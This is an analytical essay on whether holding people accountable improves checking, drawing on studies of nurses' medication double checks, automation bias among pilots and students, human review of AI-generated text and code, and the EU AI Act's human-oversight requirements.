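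Accountable staff from the account and research departments gave the research more weight than their unaccountable colleagues did, while accountable staff from the creative departments gave it less. Brown attributes this to people relying on the kind of reasoning their own supervisors respected, which was numerical analysis for account and research staff and empathy and personal judgment for creative staff. She calls this "policy bolstering". It resembles the conformity in Tetlock's experiments, except that people adopted their audience's way of deciding instead of its opinion.

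Accountability did have one sensible effect. People who received uninformative research relied more on their own judgment if they were accountable, which suggests they had examined the research closely enough to notice how little they could learn from it. But accountability also made people more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate.

Some disagreement between departments could be useful in a redundant check, because a lawyer and an accountant who each try to satisfy their own boss will probably miss different faults. The rise in confidence is more worrying. If the two disagree about a contract, their manager may side with the more confident one, who may simply have more reason to fear having to explain herself.

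### Two signatures on a child's medicine

Nurses in many hospitals must have a colleague check a medicine before they give it. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study, published in 2021, in which Westbrook and her colleagues watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital give more than 5,100 doses. For 3,563 of the doses, hospital policy required two nurses to check independently, so neither was supposed to tell the other what to expect.

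| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checked independently | 36 | 1.0% |
| Checked after one nurse had prompted the other | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Checked incompletely or not at all | 231 | 6.5% |

A nurse prompts her colleague if, for example, she names the drug before holding up the vial. The colleague is then likely to see what she expects. Anyone who counted completed double checks would have concluded that nurses were following the policy more than nine times out of ten, but the second nurse almost never checked without being prompted.

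The double checks didn't measurably reduce errors. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. But the group without a complete check was small, and after adjustment for other differences, the results were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except for bad timing, and a second nurse may not have been looking for many of these. The 36 independent checks were far too few to show whether independent checking works.

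A second check was optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses asked for one on 416 of them. Errors were less common on those 416, at 29 per 100 doses compared with 37 for the rest. A nurse who is unsure of a calculation wants her colleague to check it, whereas one who needs a signature may only want it quickly. That would explain the difference, but the nurses chose which doses to check twice, so the doses themselves may have differed.

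The study shows that two signatures can be common where independent checks are rare. It doesn't prove that accountability caused the empty checks, because every nurse worked under the same policy, so it has no comparison with nurses who weren't asked to sign.

### What happens when researchers plant the errors

Double checks look better in randomised trials. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) assigned pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to check medicines once or twice in a simulated case of sepsis. According to ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, double checks caught a wrong vial every time, while single checks caught it 54% of the time. Double checks caught a wrong dose only 33% of the time (7 of 21 pairs), and single checks 9% (2 of 22). In some pairs, the second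 nurse wrongly reassured a colleague who had voiced a doubt, or hurried her along.

In 2026, Westbrook and colleagues published another randomised trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines in 41 two-hour simulations. They checked sometimes alone and sometimes independently in pairs, in random order. The researchers planted errors among the medicines, giving the nurses 640 chances to detect one.

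| Nurses' experience | Single check | Independent double check | Two independent single checks, by calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Less than five years | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |

The last column shows what a pair would find if both nurses tried as hard as they did alone and their misses were independent. Experienced nurses came close to this. Less experienced nurses did slightly worse with a double check than alone, though that difference could easily be due to chance. They also seem to have loafed when they were the first of two checkers, since their detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone. They may have trusted a more senior colleague to catch whatever they missed.

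So enforced independence can make double checks more effective, at least for experienced nurses. It also added about five minutes to each set of medicines, and nurses overwhelmingly said they couldn't do it on a busy ward.

Westbrook now argues for ending mandatory double checks. She writes that nurses in the trial were 10% less likely to detect errors in pairs than alone. That figure seems to describe individual nurses, because the pairs caught more errors overall. She also cites an American children's intensive-care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines, where errors did not rise over 40 months. That is encouraging, but it wasn't a randomised trial, because the unit changed its policy for everyone.

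Researchers also disagree about the older evidence. Koyama and colleagues' 2020 review of 13 studies, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found too little evidence that double checks lead to fewer errors than single checks. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* replied that the two good studies that measured effectiveness both favoured double checks. One was the simulation by Douglass and colleagues.

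Even if double-checking does prevent errors, the benefit may be small. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. At those rates, a hospital would need about 1,160 double checks to prevent one error. Halligan (2025) describes plans by a British research programme to randomise groups of staff or wards to an intervention for safe single-checking, which should show more directly whether dropping the second check harms patients.

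### Box-ticking or too little time?

A nurse who prompts her colleague may be protecting herself, but she may also be busy with other patients. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of why nurses do or don't follow double-checking rules. In a survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, 85% blamed interruptions, 83% blamed staff shortages and high workload, and 65% said they couldn't always find a second nurse. Nurses elsewhere mentioned crowded medicine rooms, and junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones.

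Poor instructions can also make checks perfunctory. In one New Zealand hospital, practice varied because people weren't sure what "independent" meant. Poor instructions are a less convincing explanation for Westbrook's results, since the hospital in that study had a policy that described the procedure in detail and included a flow chart, though some nurses may never have read it. Time is a better explanation, because the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, and the checks took about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

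In another British study in the review, nurses carried out 11 of the 15 steps in a double check at least 90% of the time, but they calculated the dose independently only 30% of the time. The calculation takes time and thought, and nobody can easily see whether the second nurse has done it. A busy nurse and a defensive one would both be tempted to skip it, so it is hard to tell which explanation applies.

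Checking during quiet periods helps to distinguish the effect of workload from that of self-protection or habit. At weekends, nurses in that study followed the procedure more closely, and those in Westbrook's were more likely to complete required checks. A nurse presumably faces as much blame for a wrong dose on Sunday as on Monday, so workload probably explains at least part of the shortfall. If nurses still copied each other's answers when they had plenty of time, self-protection or habit would be a more likely cause.

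The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. A hospital that suspects its nurses of defensive box-ticking might demand more proof of each check. If the nurses are actually short of time, the extra paperwork will leave them even less time to calculate the dose.

### Flagging too much

Some reviewers protect themselves by searching the document and flagging every doubt. Signal detection theory can show when this is excessive. In its standard version, a reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each item is. Suppose these impressions average 0 for sound items and 2 for faulty ones, and that each set follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The gap of 2 is the reviewer's sensitivity. The reviewer's criterion is the threshold above which they flag an item.

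With a threshold of 1.5, she flags 69% of faulty items and 7% of sound ones. If she lowers it to 1.0, she flags 84% of faulty items and 16% of sound ones. Her sensitivity is 2 at both thresholds.

The best threshold depends on how common faults are and what each kind of mistake costs. If *d* is her sensitivity, *f* is the share of items that are faulty, and *C* is the cost of a mistake, it is

*threshold* = *d*/2 + (1/*d*) × ln[((1 − *f*)/*f*) × (*C*(false alarm)/*C*(miss))]

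Suppose 1 document in 50 is faulty and a miss harms the organisation 18 times as much as a false alarm. The organisation's best threshold is then 1.5. But the reviewer could lose her job over a miss, while a colleague has to deal with her false alarms. If a miss feels 49 times as bad to her as a false alarm, her own best threshold is 1.0. The table shows the results when she checks 1,000 documents, 20 of them faulty.

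| | Threshold 1.5 | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 14 | 17 |
| False alarms | 65 | 155 |
| Share of flagged documents that are faulty | 17% | 10% |
| Total cost, counting a false alarm as 1 | 177 | 213 |

With the lower threshold, she finds three more faults but raises 90 more false alarms, and the total cost increases by about a fifth. The organisation may lose more than this if the colleague who investigates her flags gets used to finding nothing. He might start to dismiss them, which would let some of the three extra faults through.

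A reviewer who flags a lot may work in a department with more faults rather than be flagging defensively. If 1 document in 20 is faulty and the costs stay the same, the best threshold for flagging falls to about 1.03. If only 1 in 500 is faulty, the best threshold rises to about 2.66, and a reviewer who uses it will find only a quarter of the faults. A manager who insists that she find 80% without improving her training or tools is asking her to flag too much.

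Blame can also make reviewers question too little. A reviewer whose boss complains about every delay will approve documents that she should have questioned, and auditors have reason to do the same when evaluators mark them down for investigations that find nothing. In both cases, the person who decides what to question faces different consequences from the organisation.

An organisation could reduce the gap by scoring misses and false alarms together, weighted by the harm each does. It could also let reviewers say how sure they are, instead of making them choose between flagging and approving. A reviewer could then record a small doubt without stopping the document, and someone who knows the harms involved could decide which doubts to follow up.

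### When the form does some of the work

A form can improve checking when it prompts a specific action that exposes the error. ECRI describes a 2010 simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for medicines meant for the wrong patient. Nurses detected 80% of these errors when the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identity, compared with 15% when it didn't.

A box labelled "dose checked" is much less useful than a blank for the dose the nurse worked out, because she can tick the box without calculating anything. To fill in the blank, she has to do the calculation or copy someone else's answer. Hiding the first nurse's answer until the second has entered hers makes copying harder.

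Records also help after something has gone wrong. If a patient gets a wrong dose and both nurses recorded the same wrong weight, the hospital can look for the chart they took it from. If it has only their signatures, it can do little except blame them. A detailed record can also protect a careful nurse from a manager who assumes that a bad result means careless work. These are good reasons to record what someone found, but they apply much less to records that only show a check was finished.

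How people use a form depends partly on what their colleagues consider acceptable. Patil and colleagues describe the argument that process accountability can become a bureaucratic ritual, in which employees follow accepted procedures and point to them when results are poor. They think this is more likely where everyone knows which procedures are considered good.

Experiments offer some support for the idea that accountability affects conformity. In 1986, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen taught people an explicit rule for making predictions. People held accountable for their accuracy were less likely to follow the rule and tried to find a better one. Such independence helps when the standard procedure is bad, but it can do harm when the procedure is better than anything an individual is likely to invent.

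Nurses describe similar pressures from their colleagues. In studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, newly graduated nurses skipped double checks more readily when senior nurses did, and Dutch nurses thought that a critical but friendly team made proper checks easier. These accounts do not measure how many errors the nurses caught, but they suggest that a rule about independent checks will achieve little on a ward where questioning a colleague's arithmetic seems rude.

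The wording of a request may also matter. Patil and colleagues contrast asking people to justify their views with asking them to help others understand why they see things as they do. The second request sounds less like an accusation, so it may give people less reason to write something that merely protects them. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't fully tested how much such differences affect decisions.

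### Telling real checking from its record

Tetlock told Beck, in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that conformity and self-criticism are easy to tell apart in a laboratory but much harder to distinguish outside it. An organisation can't directly observe what its reviewers are thinking, but it can look for signs of self-criticism that completing a form wouldn't produce by itself.

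The most direct test is whether reviewers catch planted faults in items they have signed off. *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation with hospital staff, scored the faults people caught separately from the steps they completed. Participants found or avoided a median of 6 out of 8 hazards, but completed a median of only 1 of the 7 steps in the double check. A supervisor who counted only steps would have underestimated how well they were doing, although 45% missed a documented allergy, which a proper double check might have caught.

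Disagreement between reviewers is another sign that they are checking independently. If two reviewers each find 90% of faults and their misses are independent, they should disagree on 18% of the faults. The chance that they agree on all of 20 planted faults is only about 2%. Perfect agreement suggests that one is copying the other, unless the faults were very easy or both reviewers have the same blind spots. Comparing the times of their entries might help show which explanation is right.

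Review times can also show that a reviewer couldn't have done the check, as when someone approves a forty-page contract after twenty seconds. But spending an hour on the contract is only weak evidence of careful checking, because people can look without thinking about what they see, as the robot's partners did.

A reviewer who has checked a dose can say what number she got and which weight she used, and her notes will vary from patient to patient. If the same sentence appears under every prescription, she may have pasted it in without checking the dose. A careful nurse may also reuse a sentence to save time, so a manager should ask a few questions before concluding that she skipped the check.

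To find out whether reviewers are giving the expected answer, an organisation could plant faults in a test document and send it to two randomly chosen groups, telling only one group that a senior colleague has approved it. If the group told of the approval reports fewer of the faults, the colleague's opinion is influencing what they find or what they are willing to report. The test involves some deception, so reviewers should know in advance that the organisation runs such tests, and no real decision should depend on the result.

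Over-flagging is easier to detect, provided the organisation knows which items were sound. It can convert a reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate into standard deviations on a bell curve and subtract the second from the first to get the reviewer's sensitivity. Hit and false-alarm rates of 69% and 7% give a sensitivity of about 2, and so do rates of 84% and 16%, so a reviewer who moves from the first pair to the second is flagging more documents without getting better at telling faulty ones from sound ones. If a department's hit rate rises from 69% to 84% after a new accountability rule while its false-alarm rate stays at 7%, sensitivity rises to about 2.5, and its reviewers have become better at telling them apart.

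## Does accountability make people check automated and AI output more carefully?

In a growing number of redundant checks, a machine makes the first check and a person decides whether to accept its output. The person can make a commission error by following a wrong recommendation, or an omission error by missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Automation bias is the tendency to make these errors by relying on the machine without adequate checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Few experiments have directly tested the effect of accountability, and their results conflict.

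### How much an automated aid can hide

Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment that shows how strong the bias can be. In simulated flights, eighty students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right.

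The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Unquestioning trust in the aid doesn't explain this, because the students thought, on average, that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Overall, they responded correctly to about 89 out of 100 events with the aid and 84 without it, so an employer would have good reason to keep it and look for a way to make people check it.

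### Students improved, but pilots didn't

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than students who didn't have to answer for anything. The researchers assigned the accountability themselves, so this is evidence that it caused the improvement. The evidence is about accuracy, though, so it gives a company no reason to expect the same benefit from making reviewers answer for their speed.

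The result was different for professionals. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of planes with computerised cockpits through simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

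The second finding can't show that accountability works once people feel accountable, because nobody assigned pilots to feel that way. A conscientious pilot may feel accountable and also check her instruments, but she might check them just as often without that feeling. Pilots who had just checked everything may also have been more willing to describe themselves as accountable.

Suppose half of 100 pilots are conscientious and verify 90% of what the automation tells them, while the other half verify 50%. Forty of the conscientious pilots feel accountable, but only 20 of the others do. The pilots who feel accountable then verify an average of 77%, and the rest 60%, even though feeling accountable doesn't change how much anyone verifies.

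An earlier paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, also reports that both students and commercial pilots who saw themselves as accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This is still a correlation, and the pilots are probably the same ones as in the 1998 paper, so it adds little evidence.

Assigned accountability might help students and not pilots because pilots already answer to an airline, a regulator and their passengers. A researcher's request for a justification may add nothing they would notice, whereas students in a laboratory start with almost nothing at stake. Accountability may also have helped the pilots a little, but the experiment was too small to detect it. If the first explanation is right, hospitals and airlines should expect less from a new accountability rule than the student results suggest, because their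 staff are already accountable for their work.

### When the aid is often wrong

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) asked 52 students to identify targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

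That is encouraging for anyone who has to use an unreliable system, but the study had only about 13 students for each combination of two reliability levels and two accountability levels. People using an aid that is wrong two times in five also see frequent errors, which remind them to check it. With a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases, they get very few such reminders, and someone who answers for her accuracy could reasonably decide that she is more likely to be wrong than the system.

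Few experiments had been published by 2019. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two on accountability in work with automation, one by Skitka and colleagues and one by Shah and Bliss. Wilkins missed the study of pilots, the only one of the three with an unfavourable result.

Wilkins then ran his own experiment, in which 40 people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half thought nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts of resources and ended with different scores. But nobody had to find the partner's mistakes, and people who think nobody is collecting data may care less about the game.

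### Experiments with AI-generated text

*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) is the most direct recent test, with six experiments and 1,370 participants. In the first, people imagined they worked for a marketing agency and decided whether to accept four social media posts written by AI. Two posts contained errors. One said a shop was open around the clock, although participants could see its real opening hours, and the other promised free shipping on every order.

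Some participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly, submit the posts to a manager and justify their decisions. Others read that a basic check was enough and that the posts could go straight to the client. Le and Kunz repeated the design with 160 retail employees, who read an AI summary of customer reviews, and again with an AI-written email about a car sale.

Researchers who ran three experiments conclude that a lack of accountability is the main driver of what they call AI complacency, or neglecting to validate AI output. In all three, people who felt less accountable were more complacent, and complacent people were more likely to accept the AI's errors.

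But people who felt less accountable did not clearly accept more errors. The published analysis splits the relationship into a part that runs through complacency and a part that doesn't. The last column below adds the two parts together. (This is only approximate, because the two parts don't add exactly when the outcome is a yes or a no.)

| What the AI got wrong | Felt accountability in the high group | In the low group | Change in the odds of accepting the error, per point less accountability felt |
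|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's opening hours | 6.07 | 5.63 | +19% |
| Free shipping | 6.07 | 5.63 | −13% |
| Summary of reviews | 6.03 | 4.87 | +3% |
| Car sale email | 6.32 | 3.56 | +20% |

People who felt less accountable were slightly less likely to accept the free shipping error, counting both the effect through complacency and the remaining effect. The remaining effect was not statistically significant for any of the four errors, so the totals are very uncertain. They weakly support the claim that making people accountable would have led them to catch the mistakes.

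These analyses seem to compare people by how accountable they said they felt rather than by which instructions they received, so they have the same weakness as the correlation among the pilots. The instructions also changed more than accountability. One group read that they should check thoroughly, and the other that a basic check would do. If the first group did check more carefully, it may have been because they were asked to rather than because they felt more accountable.

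The fourth experiment tested when low accountability matters most. Participants handled a refund request with an AI report that left out the customer's mention of a missing charger. Those who felt less accountable were more complacent when the procedure was complicated and they had several other urgent jobs. The link was not statistically distinguishable from zero under the other three combinations of complexity and workload.

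*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of research on older automation, found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it. So accountability may matter most for reviewers who have the least time to check carefully.

Le and Kunz also report that complacency reduced people's willingness to oversee AI output more strongly when their task depended on colleagues. In another of their experiments, complacency had less influence on people's tendency to accept errors when they were accountable for the outcome of their work rather than the process. This agrees with the forecasting tournament, in which people accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for process.

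### When a manager can see who follows the machine

An organisation can easily log how often each employee accepts AI recommendations, and it might hope that employees who know about the log will think harder before accepting one. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested such a log on real workers.

Almog hired 450 freelancers in the United States for $10 each to sort images into categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change their answer. A human resources specialist would review anonymous records of their performance, and 30% of the workers would get a second job at double the pay, so everyone was accountable for accuracy. Almog randomly varied whether the specialist would also see how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer.

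| | Specialist sees accuracy only | Specialist also sees reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answers switched to match the AI | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Per 1,000 images, that means 43 fewer switches and 27 fewer correct answers. The workers whose reliance was visible spent about 10% longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. These workers also didn't get better at choosing which recommendations to accept. In signal detection terms, this looks like a stricter criterion for believing the AI without any gain in sensitivity.

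Workers worried about how relying on AI would look, even though they knew the specialist had instructions to judge them on expected accuracy. Telling some of them that the specialist had heard about their strong track records made no difference. When Almog let workers choose which of their traits to emphasise in public feedback, they were more than twice as likely to choose confidence in their own judgment if the feedback would also mention their AI use.

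Their worry had some basis. Almog later paid some of the workers to rate others, and the raters had a higher chance of good pay if they favoured people who would be accurate. The raters marked people down slightly more for three extra uses of the AI's advice than for one wrong answer.

The effect also appeared when participants' pay didn't depend on what other people thought of them. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants used the recommendations less and performed worse when they were concerned about how they would look.

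The AI's advice in Almog's study was useful, so ignoring it reduced accuracy. With a bad system, the same reluctance to follow advice might prevent errors. So how often people disagree with a machine is a poor measure of how well they check it, and rewarding disagreement will produce more of it whether or not the machine is wrong.

Fear of blame can also make people rely more on algorithms. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy describe a worry among ethicists that officials will rely too heavily on algorithms because they fear punishment for departing from the advice. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's recommendation has nobody to share the blame with if the defendant commits another crime. Freelancers sorting images seem to have feared looking unsure of their own judgment, while the judge would fear looking reckless.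 In both cases the person chooses the answer that is easiest to defend, which was also the problem in Prat's model of experts who care about their reputations.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to fix wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. A company could make corrections easier without holding anybody accountable, which would avoid the distortions that come with blame.

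The current evidence is therefore very thin. A registered experiment, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, began in October 2025 and has a listed end date of December 2027. It independently varies people's trust in an AI forecasting tool and their accountability for its errors. However, the participants predict demand for products, so the results will be more relevant to taking advice than to finding rare faults.

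### Code review and peer review with language models

Reviewers of software and scientific papers increasingly work with large language models, which raises the question of who is accountable for the resulting review. Most of the evidence on this is self-reported.

In *Accountability in Code Review* (2025), Alami, Jensen and Ernst interviewed 16 software engineers and then observed focus groups reviewing code, first with colleagues and then with a language model. Engineers said they felt accountable for the quality of their code because of their personal standards, professional integrity, pride and reputation. When colleagues reviewed the code, the group came to share that feeling. Review by the language model interrupted this move to shared accountability, because engineers didn't feel they could be accountable to a machine.

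This makes sense, since a programmer who ignores a colleague's comment may have to explain why, but she can close a model's comment with a click. The study doesn't show that code reviewed by a model contains more faults, because it recorded what people said and did in small groups and did not count the bugs they missed. A model might also find faults that a colleague would be too embarrassed or polite to mention.

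In a much larger randomised trial in 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning varied whether peer reviewers were allowed to use language models. The trial did not vary accountability, so it could show the effects of allowing or forbidding the tools, but not whether reviewers who use them read more carefully when they have to answer for the result.

A conference could test whether ownership makes reviewers check AI output more carefully by letting all reviewers use the same model and telling a random half that they would have to defend each criticism to an editor. Anyone in that half who pasted in a model's objection without understanding it would have a reason to go back to the paper. Without such a trial, a declaration that "the reviewer takes full responsibility" establishes whom to blame but doesn't show that reviewers check more carefully.

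### The moral crumple zone

Some people who are responsible for checking a machine have no real chance of doing so. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can bear the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

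One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators who relied on the light misjudged what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. They made mistakes, but other people had designed the control panel that misled them.

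If a person couldn't have detected a fault, fear of punishment won't lead her to detect the next one. So a crumple zone can look like good accountability, with a named person, a record of her approval and a consequence if something goes wrong, and still not improve detection. Punishing her may even make detection worse, because the organisation can close the investigation without fixing the panel. Many overseers, unlike the safety leads in teams of AI agents, also lack the power to fix what they find.

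An overseer first needs enough time to do the job. Suppose a bank asks an employee to oversee 400 automated loan decisions in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each. If a real check takes six minutes, she can check 80 files, a fifth of the total. Even if she catches 90% of the errors in those files, she will find only about 18% of all the errors. Threatening her can't raise that figure much. The bank would have to hire more people, shorten the check, or help her pick out the files most likely to be wrong.

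A reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the machine. The students in Skitka's simulator could catch the automated aid's mistakes by checking gauges that were always accurate. An employee who sees only an applicant's score and a confident explanation of it has no independent way to check either. She needs the original documents, some idea of where the system tends to fail, and the outcomes of earlier decisions. Even then, she has to think about what she reads. When people inspected circuit boards that a robot had already inspected, they missed defects even in areas they had uncovered.

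The third requirement is authority. The employee must be able to reverse a decision or stop the system without having to persuade her manager each time. If the bank questions her whenever she overrules the machine but never when she agrees with it, she has this authority in name only. The bank should review some decisions where she agreed and some where she overruled it.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

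The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts several of these requirements into law for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. An organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The supplier must design the system so that those people can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The Act doesn't list time separately, although "support" could include it.

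Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, has a stricter rule. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. One of them can be the person operating the system, and the logs must identify both. The Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. These exceptions exclude from the rule some of the cases where a false match could do the most harm.

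The rules for these uses do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometric identification and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

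The two-person rule could be valuable because either person can block a false match. Suppose a system produces 100 matches, 10 of them false, and each checker rejects 70% of the false ones. If they judge independently, both will wrongly confirm about 1 of the 10. If the second always follows the first, they will confirm 3. But independent checkers also reject more true matches. If each mistakenly rejects 5% of the 90 true matches, together they will reject about 9, compared with 4 or 5 if the second follows the first.

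Two checkers who enter their verdicts separately may not be independent, because they can still see each other's verdicts. In Cymek and Manzey's experiments, seeing the first checker's verdict made second checkers less careful. Hiding the first verdict would help, but the machine's match could still mislead both checkers, since both see it before they start.

Adding a second person may not fix weak checking of automation. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a flight simulator. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation didn't announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events.

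The logs will make each checker identifiable but won't show whether she was right. To find that out, someone has to establish who was really in the picture, and the Act does not require organisations to measure how many false matches their checkers catch. They must keep the logs for at least six months, but a wrongful identification might take longer than that to come to light. A police force could comply fully, with two signatures on every match, and not know whether the second person had ever stopped a mistake.
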